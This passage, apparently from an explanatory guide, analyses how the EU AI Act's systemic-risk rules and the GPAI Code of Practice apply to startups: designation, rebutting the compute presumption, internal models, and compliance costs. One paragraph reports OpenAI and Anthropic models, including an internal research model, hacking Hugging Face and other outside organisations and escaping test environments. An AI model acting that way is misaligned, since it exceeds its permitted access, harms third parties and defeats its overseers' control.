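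The model's parameters, data and compute weigh against designation, but its autonomy, tools and test results weigh in favour, and the Act presumes that it has a high impact because of its reach. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, so the startup could not rely on low compute to avoid designation. Distillation is a likely route to designation because the model gains abilities from a stronger model whose training compute the startup does not have to count.

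A startup with few customers could also come to the Commission's attention under criterion (d). If it trained a general language model to process and generate DNA sequences as well as text, the Commission could take that into account even though the training used little compute.

Designation gives the startup less time to prepare than the compute threshold does. The moment when the Article 55 duties begin depends on how the model enters the tier:

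| Route into the systemic-risk tier | When the Article 55 duties start | Reassessment under Article 52(5) |
|---|---|---|
| The model passes 10^25 FLOP and the provider notifies | When the model passes the threshold | No |
| The model passes 10^25 FLOP, the provider does not notify and the Commission designates it | When the model passed the threshold, before the designation | No |
| The Commission designates the model under Annex XIII | When the Commission informs the provider of its decision | Yes, after six months at the earliest |

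Failing to notify therefore does not postpone a startup's duties, and it can lead to a fine. A startup whose model the Commission designates under Annex XIII has no duties before the decision, but the Act gives it no transition period afterwards. It should get some warning, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles it to be heard before the Commission decides against it. If it has already published the model under an open licence, it loses the open-source exemption on the day it learns of the decision, and it cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded.

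### Alerts from the scientific panel and reassessment

The Commission may designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons and describe the relevant facts. An alert does not itself change the model's status, and the Commission may decide against designation.

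A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation under Annex XIII once six months have passed since the decision. The provider must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since that decision. For example, if the Commission designated the distilled model on 1 October 2027, the startup could apply from 1 April 2028. The Commission has to take the request into account, but it may decline to reassess. If it reassesses the model and maintains the designation, the startup has to wait another six months before it can ask again.

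Because this procedure requires new reasons, a startup cannot use it to argue that the original decision was wrong. It has to make that case before the Commission decides, or challenge the decision in the EU courts. Progress by other developers may provide a new reason. The standard for high-impact capabilities rises with the best models, so a model that was close to them in October may be well behind by April. A fall in the number of business users could be another new reason.

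### Models used only inside the company

A startup may train a large model without offering it to customers, for example to write its own software or to generate training data for a smaller model. The Act's rules for GPAI models apply to such a model only if the startup has placed it on the EU market. Internal use counts as placing it on the market if it is essential to a service for others, so a startup that uses an unreleased model to translate its customers' documents is a provider. The European Commission says that internal use counts "at least" in such cases or where it affects people's rights, so it is unclear whether use by only the startup's own engineers counts.

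*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines the arguments for and against applying the Act to internal models. The case against starts with Article 2(1)(a), which applies the Act to AI systems that a company places on the market or "puts into service", but mentions only placing on the market for GPAI models. The definition of a GPAI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. Under Recital 97, providers' obligations should apply once the model is on the market. Article 2's exclusions for scientific research and for testing before release also support this case.

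The argument Pistillo finds more persuasive for covering internal models is based on how companies use them. A company that uses its model as a coding agent, for example, connects it to an interface, tools and the company's own files, which makes the model part of an AI system. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". According to recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. The Act would then cover the model even if only employees used the agent.

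Pistillo also considers a broader reading, in which any use in the provider's own business counts as placing the model on the market, but accepts that this would remove most of the difference between the two terms. Another argument is that if the Act covered internal AI systems but excluded those built on GPAI models, it would regulate the less capable systems and miss those that could do the most harm.

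The exclusion for scientific research would probably not help a startup that uses a model to develop its next product. Pistillo reads the exclusion as covering only models that a company both develops and uses solely for science. Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately, and the exclusion for that research ends once a model or system is on the market or in service.

The argument for coverage relies on a recital to extend the wording of Article 2(1)(a). This is its weak point, because recitals cannot create duties that the articles do not contain. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the matter. The case for coverage is stronger if a company's staff use the model in their daily work than if its developers are only testing it.

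The words "in the Union" may also make the argument stronger against European startups than against American laboratories. A startup whose staff use an internal agent in Paris is plainly using it in the EU, while a laboratory whose staff use one only in San Francisco can dispute that it is. Most startups will not need to resolve this question, because they train large models to sell access to them or publish them, and a planned release is enough to require early notification. The question matters more to a startup that keeps a large model to itself and sells only smaller models distilled from it. The European Commission encourages informal contact with the AI Office during the training of models with systemic risk, so such a startup could raise the question then.

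In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later reported that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) uses the case to argue that companies cannot assume the Act excludes models they keep in-house. In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Commission's answer would matter to startups too, because the same definitions apply to them.

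### Notifications, designations and the public list so far

Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish the notifications it receives, and there is no public count of them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU.

No qualified alert or designation has been publicly confirmed. The panel's chair and vice-chair met the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, in November 2026, and Uuk's description of the meeting mentions neither. The Commission's only known action on the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic has been to request information, including how many incidents there were and how the companies have changed their safety practices.

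Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The article sets no date for the first list. The Commission's page on the article does not link to a list, and it is unclear whether one exists.

A list of models with systemic risk would help startups that modify other companies' models. When the original model's training compute is unknown, the limit at which such a startup becomes a provider is a hundred times higher if the model has systemic risk than if it doesn't. Without a list, the startup may not know which limit applies. It could ask the original provider, but providers have no general duty to publish a model's classification.

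Outsiders also have few ways to check the compute figures that notification depends on. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and two other civil society organisations argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including compute figures.

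## How can a provider rebut the presumption of systemic risk?

A startup whose model will pass 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission even if it expects the model to be mediocre. Article 52(2) lets it argue in the same filing that the model presents no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the model is no longer classified as a systemic-risk model, and the startup has only the ordinary duties in Article 53.

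### The wording of Article 52(2) and (3)

Three phrases in paragraph 2, as the European Commission reproduces it, set the standard:

- "Sufficiently substantiated arguments" means that the provider has to bring evidence. The Commission does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. In its Guidelines, the European Commission places the burden of producing evidence against the presumption on the provider.
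- "Exceptionally" suggests that legislators expected most models above the threshold to stay in the tier.
- "Due to its specific characteristics" means that the reason must lie in the model. A startup cannot rely on having thirty employees or a small budget.

Under paragraph 3, the Commission must reject the provider's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider was unable to demonstrate that the model presents no systemic risk. Taken literally, this wording requires rejection only when both conditions are met, which leaves unclear what happens if an argument is well documented but unconvincing. The gap probably has no practical effect, because paragraph 2 already requires the arguments to demonstrate the absence of systemic risk.

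The Guidelines add a test for providers that dispute that their models have high-impact capabilities. The European Commission asks whether their arguments are "manifestly calling into question this presumption". The word "manifestly" is not in Article 52 but appears in Article 3(5) of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 law on large online platforms, which has a similar exception for companies above its size thresholds. A provider need not remove all doubt, but the evidence against the presumption has to be plain. A provider whose model trails the best ones by a few points would probably fail the test.

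### Two lines of argument

*EU AI Act*, a memo by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes two ways to contest the classification. The provider can show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that it has them but still presents no systemic risk. The Guidelines recognise both.

The first argument is the more natural one for a startup, but it fits the wording of the article less well. Article 52(2) applies to the provider of a model that meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which is having high-impact capabilities. Read literally, this means the provider has to concede the capabilities before it can argue about the risk. The accounting firm EY (2025) reads the paragraph this way, describing it as a chance to argue that a model with high capabilities presents no systemic risk because of its characteristics. On this reading, a startup whose model was not very capable would have nothing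 to argue, even though the presumption is least accurate for such a model.

Recital 112 supports a wider reading. In Mishcon de Reya's published version, a model that meets "the applicable threshold for high-impact capabilities" should be presumed to have systemic risk, but the provider can show that it is an exception. A model can exceed a compute threshold and still lack high-impact capabilities. The European Commission reaches the same result through the definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without those capabilities cannot have systemic risk. The wider reading seems better because Article 51(2) only "presumes" the capabilities, and a provider should be able to contest a presumption.

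The second argument matches the article's wording but is much harder to make. A startup with few customers can say that its model has little reach, but it would still have to rule out foreseeable harm, and one malicious customer could do a lot of damage. The European Commission accepts that a model with high-impact capabilities may present no systemic risk, but gives no example. A possible example is a language model that writes and translates as well as the best ones but has almost no ability in chemistry, biology or programming. Its provider might still do better with the first argument, that the model's capabilities as a whole do not match those of the leading models.

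### Whether safety measures count

The European Commission does not accept safety measures, whether in place or planned, as grounds for leaving the systemic-risk tier, so a startup cannot leave it by arguing that its model refuses dangerous requests. In the Commission's view, such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider has to keep assessing and reducing. The startup can count the same measures towards its Article 55 duties.

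The European Commission puts this slightly less firmly in its FAQ. Its answer on safety measures begins "Generally, no", and it adds that a provider may contest the classification if the model would present no systemic risk even without those measures.

Training data is a difficult case. A model trained without research on dangerous viruses will know less virology. The Commission lists data curation among the facts that bear on a model's capabilities, which suggests that a startup could rely on the removal of such research as a characteristic of the model. But if the startup removed the data for safety reasons, the Commission could call the removal a mitigation. The startup would be wise to present test results showing what the model cannot do, even after someone has tried to train the missing knowledge back in.

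### Evidence and timing

The European Commission expects a provider that disputes its model's capabilities to submit what it knows at the time of notification about the capabilities the model has or will have. This includes benchmark results, either actual or forecast. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe:

- the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of training examples
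- how they selected and processed the data, and how they trained the model
- the types of input and output
- the tools the model is likely to use and how much text it can handle at once.

The last item matters because a model with a web browser and a long memory can do things that a short written test would miss.

A startup often has to notify the Commission before training begins, so it has to forecast the model's capabilities. It trains a series of small models, for example with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and tests each one. It then fits a curve to the scores and extends it to the planned amount of compute. This method is more reliable for a model's general ability to predict text than for particular tasks, where scores can rise suddenly. A credible forecast therefore gives a range. It also accounts for any later training the startup has planned.

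A startup has to submit its arguments "with" the notification, so it has two weeks to prepare them once it knows that the model will pass the threshold. The European Commission says it may consider new information submitted later, when it becomes available, citing proportionality and the provider's right to good administration. But this is discretionary and concerns additional information, so a startup that sends a notification without arguments and makes its first ones three months later risks having them disregarded. It would be safer to file a short case on time and list the test results that will follow.

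### An example at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a startup in Ghent plans a model with 120 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. Pre-training will take 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP and later training another 6 × 10^23, for a total of 1.5 × 10^25. The startup completes this estimate on 1 February 2027 and has until 15 February to notify. It attaches the following results, which are invented, as are the tests:

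| Test | Startup's model (forecast and range) | Average of the five leading models | Best open model below 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 71% (66–76%) | 93% | 74% |
| Repairing faults in real software | 44% (36–52%) | 86% | 47% |
| Long computer tasks without help | 18% (10–26%) | 69% | 21% |

The startup's best argument is that its model does not meet the definition of high-impact capabilities, which must "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. Its model falls short of them on every test, even at the top of the forecast range. The model's compute also supports this argument, because the European Commission takes into account how far a model exceeds the threshold, and this one exceeds it by only 50%. If the leading models used around 10^27 FLOP, the startup's model used less than a sixtieth of that.

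The startup can also point to the last column, where an open model that is below the threshold and has not been designated by the Commission does slightly better than the startup's on every test. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a 2025 guide on Hugging Face, suggests this kind of comparison. Its example is a model that falls below models outside the tier on the capabilities listed in an appendix to the Code of Practice's safety chapter. The legal test is different, because it refers only to the most advanced models. But the presumption looks wrong for a model in the tier if better models remain outside it.

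The Commission could reply that the tests are too narrow, because they measure science, programming and office work, while systemic risk concerns such things as help with weapons, attacks on computer networks and escape from human control. It could ask for results in those areas with tools switched on, and for evidence that the startup tried hard to get the model's best performance. It could also doubt the forecast, since the startup controls the later training and every version from the same pre-training run counts as the same model.

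The Commission could also rely on the word "exceptionally". If the leading models use 10^27 FLOP, almost every model just above 10^25 FLOP will trail them, so a startup whose model trails like the rest is hardly an exception. Under recital 111, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's site, the threshold "should be adjusted over time" to reflect better algorithms and hardware. The Commission could therefore argue that if the threshold catches too many models, it should be raised. The startup would answer that it should not have to meet the obligations of a leading laboratory until that happens. The definition of high-impact capabilities also sets no limit on how many models may fall short of it.

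### Which models are "the most advanced"?

The outcome depends heavily on the comparison group, which the Act does not define. The plural "models" suggests more than the single best model. The group could be the newest releases of three or four laboratories, or it could also include last year's leaders. A wider group would weaken the startup's case, but a very wide one would be hard to reconcile with the moving standard in the Guidelines. A model should not count as one of the most advanced in 2027 just because it matches the best models of 2024.

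The Act also leaves unclear whether unreleased models count. It refers to capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models, without saying whether those models must be on the market or who must have recorded the capabilities. If a laboratory's internal models count, the standard is higher and the startup's model is further behind, but the startup cannot cite results it has never seen. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that even the meaning of "frontier" still depends partly on providers' own criteria and internal knowledge. To compare its model with the frontier, a small company therefore depends on what its largest competitors choose to publish.

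It is also unclear whether a model has to match the leaders in every capability. Suppose the Ghent model did as well as the best ones at finding security flaws but trailed them in everything else. The Commission would have a good reason to keep it in the tier, since one dangerous ability can be enough to cause large-scale harm. The startup could reply that the definition uses the plural "capabilities".

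Startups that notify early are at a disadvantage because the European Commission assesses whether a model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". The Ghent startup would release its model in the autumn, but the Commission would compare its forecast capabilities with the leading models of February. The leading models will probably have improved by autumn, so the startup should send updated comparisons while the Commission is deciding.

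Under a moving standard, a model can also stop counting as advanced even though it can still do as much harm as the leading models of two years earlier. The danger may have fallen if defences have improved or if the same abilities are available everywhere. The Act's definitions favour the startup here, because they tie systemic risk to the most advanced models and set no absolute level of danger.

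The gaps in the table are large enough to give the startup the better case on the Act's wording, provided that tests of dangerous abilities show similar gaps. If its software score were 80% instead of 44%, its argument would probably fail the "manifestly" test.

### While the Commission decides

The European Commission confirms that filing arguments does not suspend any of the provider's duties. Neither the Act nor the Guidelines set a deadline for the Commission's answer.

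Notifying the Commission early can help. If the Ghent startup begins pre-training on 1 March and trains at an even pace for 120 days, it passes 10^25 FLOP on 23 May. Filing on 15 February gives the Commission 14 weeks to decide before the presumption takes effect. A startup that discovers only in May that it has crossed the threshold is subject to the duties immediately and may have to perform them until the Commission decides.

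If the European Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it first sends the provider a draft decision. The provider can respond and see its file, and the final decision has to give reasons. These rights come from the Charter of Fundamental Rights, as they do before a designation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets more detailed procedural rules, but only for the Commission's evaluations of models and for proceedings that may lead to fines. It gives a company facing a fine at least 21 days to comment on preliminary findings, but a startup contesting its classification has no guaranteed minimum time to respond.

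Acceptance takes effect when the Commission informs the provider, and it does not cancel duties from before then. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that its information was seriously incomplete or wrong. The Commission may then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model under Annex XIII. If the Ghent startup trained its model further and the software score rose to 80%, the startup would have to report this.

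The European Commission says its decision may reflect uncertainty in the evidence and set conditions for a later reassessment. For a model that does not exist yet, the Commission might accept the startup's forecast and require the actual results after training.

A startup that wants to publish its model's weights should wait until the Commission decides on its rebuttal. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the startup can regain the open-source exemption. If the Commission rejects it after the weights are public, the startup will have Article 55 duties for a model it can no longer withdraw.

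### After a rejection

If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the model is still classified as having systemic risk, and the Act gives the provider no right to file again. Only providers of models that the Commission designated under Annex XIII can request a reassessment after six months.

The difference is hard to justify. Either kind of model can fall behind as other developers progress, but only the provider of a designated model has a right to raise this later. A startup that accepted its classification in 2027 has no formal procedure for removing it in 2029, even if its model is far from the frontier by then. It can send the Commission new information and hope for a review, or wait for a higher threshold. The rebuttal procedure is more generous in another respect, because the provider can rely on any relevant facts, not only new ones. A startup can also make a new case for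 its next model if that model comes from a new pre-training run.

The company can also ask the General Court, which hears companies' cases against EU institutions, to annul the rejection. It has to wait for the final decision, because the draft is only a preparatory step. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows two months from the day the company receives the decision, and the court's rules add ten days. A company that misses this deadline generally cannot contest the decision later, for example when the Commission fines it. A startup that notifies without arguments probably has nothing to challenge, because the Act itself places the model in the tier and the Commission takes no decision that a court could review.

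Quinn Emanuel describes the Commission's discretion to accept or reject rebuttals as broad. In technical matters, EU judges usually check that the Commission got the facts right, followed the procedure, gave adequate reasons and made no manifest error. They do not carry out their own assessment. A startup is therefore more likely to succeed by challenging the legal test than by disputing how the Commission read a benchmark. Because the Guidelines do not bind the court, the startup could argue that "manifestly" has no basis in Article 52, or that the Commission chose too wide a group of advanced models.

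If the action succeeds, the court annuls the rejection and the Commission has to decide again. The company's duties continue while the case is pending, unless the court suspends the decision. To get a suspension, the company has to show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and the cost of compliance alone rarely qualifies.

In the nearest precedent, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, challenged the Commission's refusal to exempt it from the Digital Markets Act. The General Court's president declined to suspend the decision, and the court dismissed the case in July 2024. Even under an expedited procedure, the case took eight months, which is a long time in the commercial life of an AI model.

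### The record so far and the value of filing

No attempt to rebut the presumption is public, and neither is any decision on one, so a startup cannot look to past decisions to learn how large a gap is enough. Providers may still have tried, since the Commission need not publish notifications and an accepted argument would leave little public record.

Providers can expect questions about how they classified their models. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler says the Office now expects companies to have checked the criteria for systemic risk.

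Supporters can argue that the procedure corrects the main weakness of a compute threshold, which is that it catches models that used a lot of computing power without becoming very capable. The Hugging Face guide describes the procedure as potentially useful for very large models built mainly for research. Preparing a case should also be affordable, because a competent developer already has most of the technical information and runs many of the tests for its own purposes.

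The objection is that a startup's duties continue while the Commission decides. It has to prepare to comply with Article 55 while arguing that the article should not apply to its model, often with the same few engineers. Quinn Emanuel points out that many models above the threshold are much smaller than the well-known ones, and that higher compliance costs make them less competitive. Even a successful rebuttal cannot recover money already spent on security or testing. Investors and customers also have to wait for a decision that has no deadline and that the Commission can later reverse.

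A startup risks little by filing a rebuttal if its model is clearly less capable than the leading models and it notifies the Commission months before crossing the threshold. It could also avoid years of evaluations and incident reporting. If the model is close to the frontier, a rebuttal is unlikely to succeed, and the startup's engineers would do better to spend their time meeting the systemic-risk duties. In either case, the startup should budget as if the Commission will reject the rebuttal.

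## What does the Code of Practice ask of smaller signatories?

A startup in the systemic-risk tier has to turn the broad duties of Article 55 into specific tests, reports and staff responsibilities. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to do this. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to every provider, while its Safety and Security chapter, which contains ten commitments, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Small signatories may organise and report this work more simply, but the largest concessions depend on the model's capabilities and risks, so they are also available to large companies such as Google.

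### What signing does

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the European Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board have found the Code adequate, so a company that signs can rely on it to show that it meets its duties. To sign, a senior executive completes a form and sends it to the AI Office. There is no deadline, and a company can withdraw at any time. It can also sign only part of the Code. The American company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

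Signing does not prove compliance. The Act reserves the "presumption of conformity" for harmonised standards, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as offering it. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Signing also adds no legal duties, since the European Commission treats the Code as guidance on existing duties. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by mid-2027. Signatories can then decide whether to sign the new version.

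A company that does not sign has to tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing those measures with the ones in the Code. A startup that does not sign, hoping to save work, would still have to study the Code closely, and it should expect more requests for information and for access to its model. But it could choose a cheaper method wherever it can show that the method is good enough. The Code's concessions to small companies apply only to signatories, but a startup outside the Code could cite them as evidence of what the Commission accepts.

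Companies that have no systemic-risk model and no plans for one may also sign the safety chapter if they name the models they will apply it to.

### Planning and assessing the risks

Under Commitment 1, the company writes a Safety and Security Framework. This describes when the company will test its models, what level of risk it will accept, what protections it will add as models become more capable, who is responsible, and when it expects its models to reach the next level of risk. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It must review the framework every 12 months after release, or sooner if something important changes.

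The Ghent startup from the previous section notified the Commission on 15 February 2027. As a signatory, it would have to approve its framework by 15 March, two weeks after pre-training begins, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The Article 55 duties start when the model passes 10^25 FLOP on 23 May, almost ten weeks after the Code's first deadline.

Commitment 2 requires a list of the systemic risks that the model could create, with scenarios for how each might happen. The company has to look for risks of its own, but four are compulsory:

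- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Commitment 3 requires the company to analyse each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, working out how the harm could occur, and estimating its probability and severity. The estimate can be as simple as "moderate", but the tests must be "at least state-of-the-art". Testers must get the model's best performance by giving it tools, adjusting its instructions and training it further, and they must match the skill of the people likely to misuse it. Qualified outside evaluators normally have to test the model too.

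As part of monitoring after release, the company has to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot hold back their findings for more than 30 business days.

Under Commitment 4, the company uses its risk analysis to decide whether the model's risks are acceptable. It defines measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, and adds a safety margin for errors in its tests. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it has to add protections and repeat the assessment, and it may have to delay the release or withdraw the model. This could be the most expensive commitment for a startup with one product, because a bad result could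 leave it with nothing to sell.

### Protecting the model

Under Commitment 5, the company adds safety measures, such as filtering the training data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests or limiting who can use it. These measures must withstand deliberate attacks and suit the way the company releases the model, which is harder for companies that publish their models' weights.

Commitment 6 requires the company to protect its model against theft and unauthorised access by insiders and outside criminals. Samwald and colleagues define the outside threat as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The chapter's fourth appendix lists the expected protections, which include encrypting the parameters, keeping a register of every copy, checking the backgrounds of staff with access, and having a security team respond to alerts. These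 duties end when the company publishes the parameters or securely deletes them, so a startup that publishes its model needs this protection only until release.

### Reports, responsibilities and records

Commitment 7 requires the company to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model. The report describes the model, explains why the model's risks are acceptable, and gives the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also covers the protections, any reports by outside evaluators, and plans for the next six months. The company must update the report when the reasoning in it no longer holds, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company may send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

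Commitment 8 requires the company to decide who oversees systemic risk, who manages it, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks that the system functions. The company must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and encourage employees to raise concerns.

Under Commitment 9, the company tracks serious incidents and reports them to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. The time limit for the first report starts when the company learns that its model was involved:

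| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A company must file a report if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It keeps the records for at least five years.

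Commitment 10 requires the company to document the model, its tests and its safety measures in detail and to keep these records for at least ten years after release. The company must also publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### Where the Code scales its demands

The chapter contains many adjustments to its requirements, but only a few refer to company size. In the table, a "similarly safe" model is one that a company can show is no riskier than a suitable reference model.

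| Clause | What it allows | Depends on | What it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recital (a) | Less advanced methods, if they conclusively rule out systemic risk | Risk | State-of-the-art work on remote risks |
| Recital (c) | Scrutiny and paperwork in proportion to the risk | Risk | Detail in assessments and reports |
| Recital (f) | Credit for more efficient methods that are at least as safe | Risk | The cost of the usual method |
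| Recital (h) | Simplified compliance for SMEs and SMCs | Size | Nothing by itself |
| Measure 1.2 | Lighter tests between full assessments, and reuse of earlier work | Risk | Repeated tests |
| Measures 2.2 and 3.1 | Scenarios and research suited to the risk | Risk | Analysts' time |
| Measure 3.5 | No free access for evaluators if the model is similarly safe | Risk | Setting up and supporting access |
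| Measure 3.5 | Possible AI Office help with monitoring | Size | Depends on the help |
| Commitment 6 | No security commitment if a downloadable model is more capable | Risk | The whole commitment |
| Measure 6.2 | Different protections with the same effect | Resources | Rebuilding existing systems |
| Measure 6.2 | Protections added in stages as capabilities grow | Risk | Early spending |
| Commitment 7 | A less detailed Model Report for SMEs and SMCs | Size and resources | Writing time |
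| Measure 7.6 | No six-monthly update if the model is unchanged, about to be replaced or similarly safe | Risk | Up to two updates a year |
| Measure 8.1 | Simpler governance for SMEs and SMCs | Size | A board committee and some senior posts |
| Commitment 9 and Measure 9.2 | Staffing and detail suited to the incident | Risk | Work on less serious incidents |
| Measure 10.2 | No public summaries if similarly safe | Risk | Editing and publication |
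| Appendix 3.3 | Fewer tests of safeguards that matter less to the decision | Risk | Testing time |
| Appendix 3.5 | No outside evaluation if similarly safe | Risk | Evaluators' fees |
| Appendix 3.5 | No outside evaluation if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator | Resources | Fees, though the company must allow for the added uncertainty |
| Appendix 3.5 | Possible AI Office help with outside evaluation | Size | Depends on the help |

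Any signatory may also refer to earlier reports instead of repeating them, or write a single Model Report for closely related models. Under a similar principle in the Copyright chapter, proportionate measures should reflect the provider's size, according to *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs.

The size-based relief is clearest in Measure 8.1. A large signatory meets the measure if, among other things, it assigns risk oversight to a board committee or an independent body, appoints a senior executive for risk who does not also run research or products, and has an internal audit function. In an SME or SMC, one board member can oversee the risks, one executive can monitor them, and the board can periodically check these arrangements itself. The sentence on small companies does not repeat the ban on combining the monitoring job with research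 or product work, so a founder could probably do both, which would save a salary but remove a check on the founder.

A small company may cut detail from its Model Report only "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints", and it still has to run the tests that the report describes. Recital (h) suggests that small companies may be exempt from some reporting commitments, but none of the ten commitments contains such an exemption. A startup that wants one would have to ask the AI Office.

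The exemption from Commitment 6 could save much more. It applies if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. The Ghent startup forecast that its model would score slightly below the best open model on all three tests, so it might qualify. But the upper ends of the forecast ranges were above the open model's scores, so the startup cannot rely on the exemption when it plans its security in February. Later training could also end the exemption. The chapter does not explain how to compare two models when each is better at something.

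The cybersecurity duty in Article 55 has no such exemption. A signatory can point out that the Commission has found the Code, including its exemption, adequate. A company that has not signed the Code would have to justify weaker security itself.

### Why "similarly safe" helps a second model more than a first

Appendix 2 lets a company compare its model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, or have completed the full assessment and had its Model Report sent to the AI Office. The company also needs enough information about the reference model, and there must be no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

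The new model must then create no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on suitable benchmarks, and have no other known feature that materially increases the risk. Small gains in capability are acceptable if they do not materially raise the risk. If the reference model later loses that status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

These conditions favour companies that already have models in the tier. Samwald and colleagues assume that a company knows enough about its own models. The same assumption applies to another company's model only if the company has the parameters and all the information it would need for a full assessment. A competitor's closed model will rarely qualify.

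Open models can also be difficult to use as safe reference models. Suppose the open model in the Ghent comparison came out in 2026 and its provider never sent the AI Office a Model Report because the model was below the threshold. The startup could use that model to claim the exemption from Commitment 6, but not as a safe reference model. It could use an open model from before July 2025 as the reference, but its own model is likely to be more capable than the older one. The startup would probably have to pay for the full assessment of its first model, including outside evaluators, and could use "similarly safe" status only for a later model.

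Even then, the startup still needs a framework and a Model Report, has to run its own tests and must report incidents.

### What stays the same for a small company

The Code gives SMEs no extra time to write a framework or report an incident. If its model contributes to disrupting a power grid, a small company has two days to report it, the same as a large one, so it needs someone available at weekends. It also has to analyse all four compulsory risks with state-of-the-art tests, and it cannot use a smaller safeguards budget as a reason to accept more risk. Unless the Commitment 6 exemption applies, its security has to stop the same €1 million attack as a large company's.

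Limited resources increase a company's work in one case. Appendix 4.5 requires a company without adequate security expertise of its own to obtain regular independent reviews, which a company with a strong security team may be able to avoid.

Keeping these demands the same for companies of all sizes makes sense because a model that can help someone build a weapon is equally dangerous whether its provider has 30 employees or 30,000, and criminals may prefer to steal it from a company with weaker defences. The case for equal treatment is weaker for documents and procedures, where the Code makes most of its concessions to smaller companies.

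### What the work might cost

The chapter gives some guidelines for staffing but no budget. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days of testing appropriate for most risks and methods. Evaluators should have expertise, shown for example by a relevant doctorate, three years' experience in the field or the design of a widely used test.

If two people spend 20 business days on each of the four compulsory risks, the tests take 160 person-days, or almost nine months of work for one person. Finding outside evaluators can take another month, since the chapter gives a public call of 20 business days as an example of sufficient effort. A startup that wants to release its model on 1 October should therefore open its call by early August and have a nearly finished model ready for testing by early September.

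As an illustration, a startup with 40 employees might need two evaluators, two security specialists, one person for reports and incidents, and a half-time lawyer. At an assumed €150,000 per full-time post, these 5.5 posts would cost €825,000 a year and make up 14% of the workforce. Computing power, outside evaluators and managers' time would be extra. A startup that already employs security staff would need fewer new people.

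On the same assumptions, an exemption from Commitment 6 might cut the two security posts and lower the cost to €525,000, although a sensible company would still protect its model. The simpler governance in Measure 8.1 might save one senior salary. The total is lower than the likely cost of training the model, but it recurs every year and requires specialists the largest laboratories also want to hire.

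### How the provisions for small companies changed

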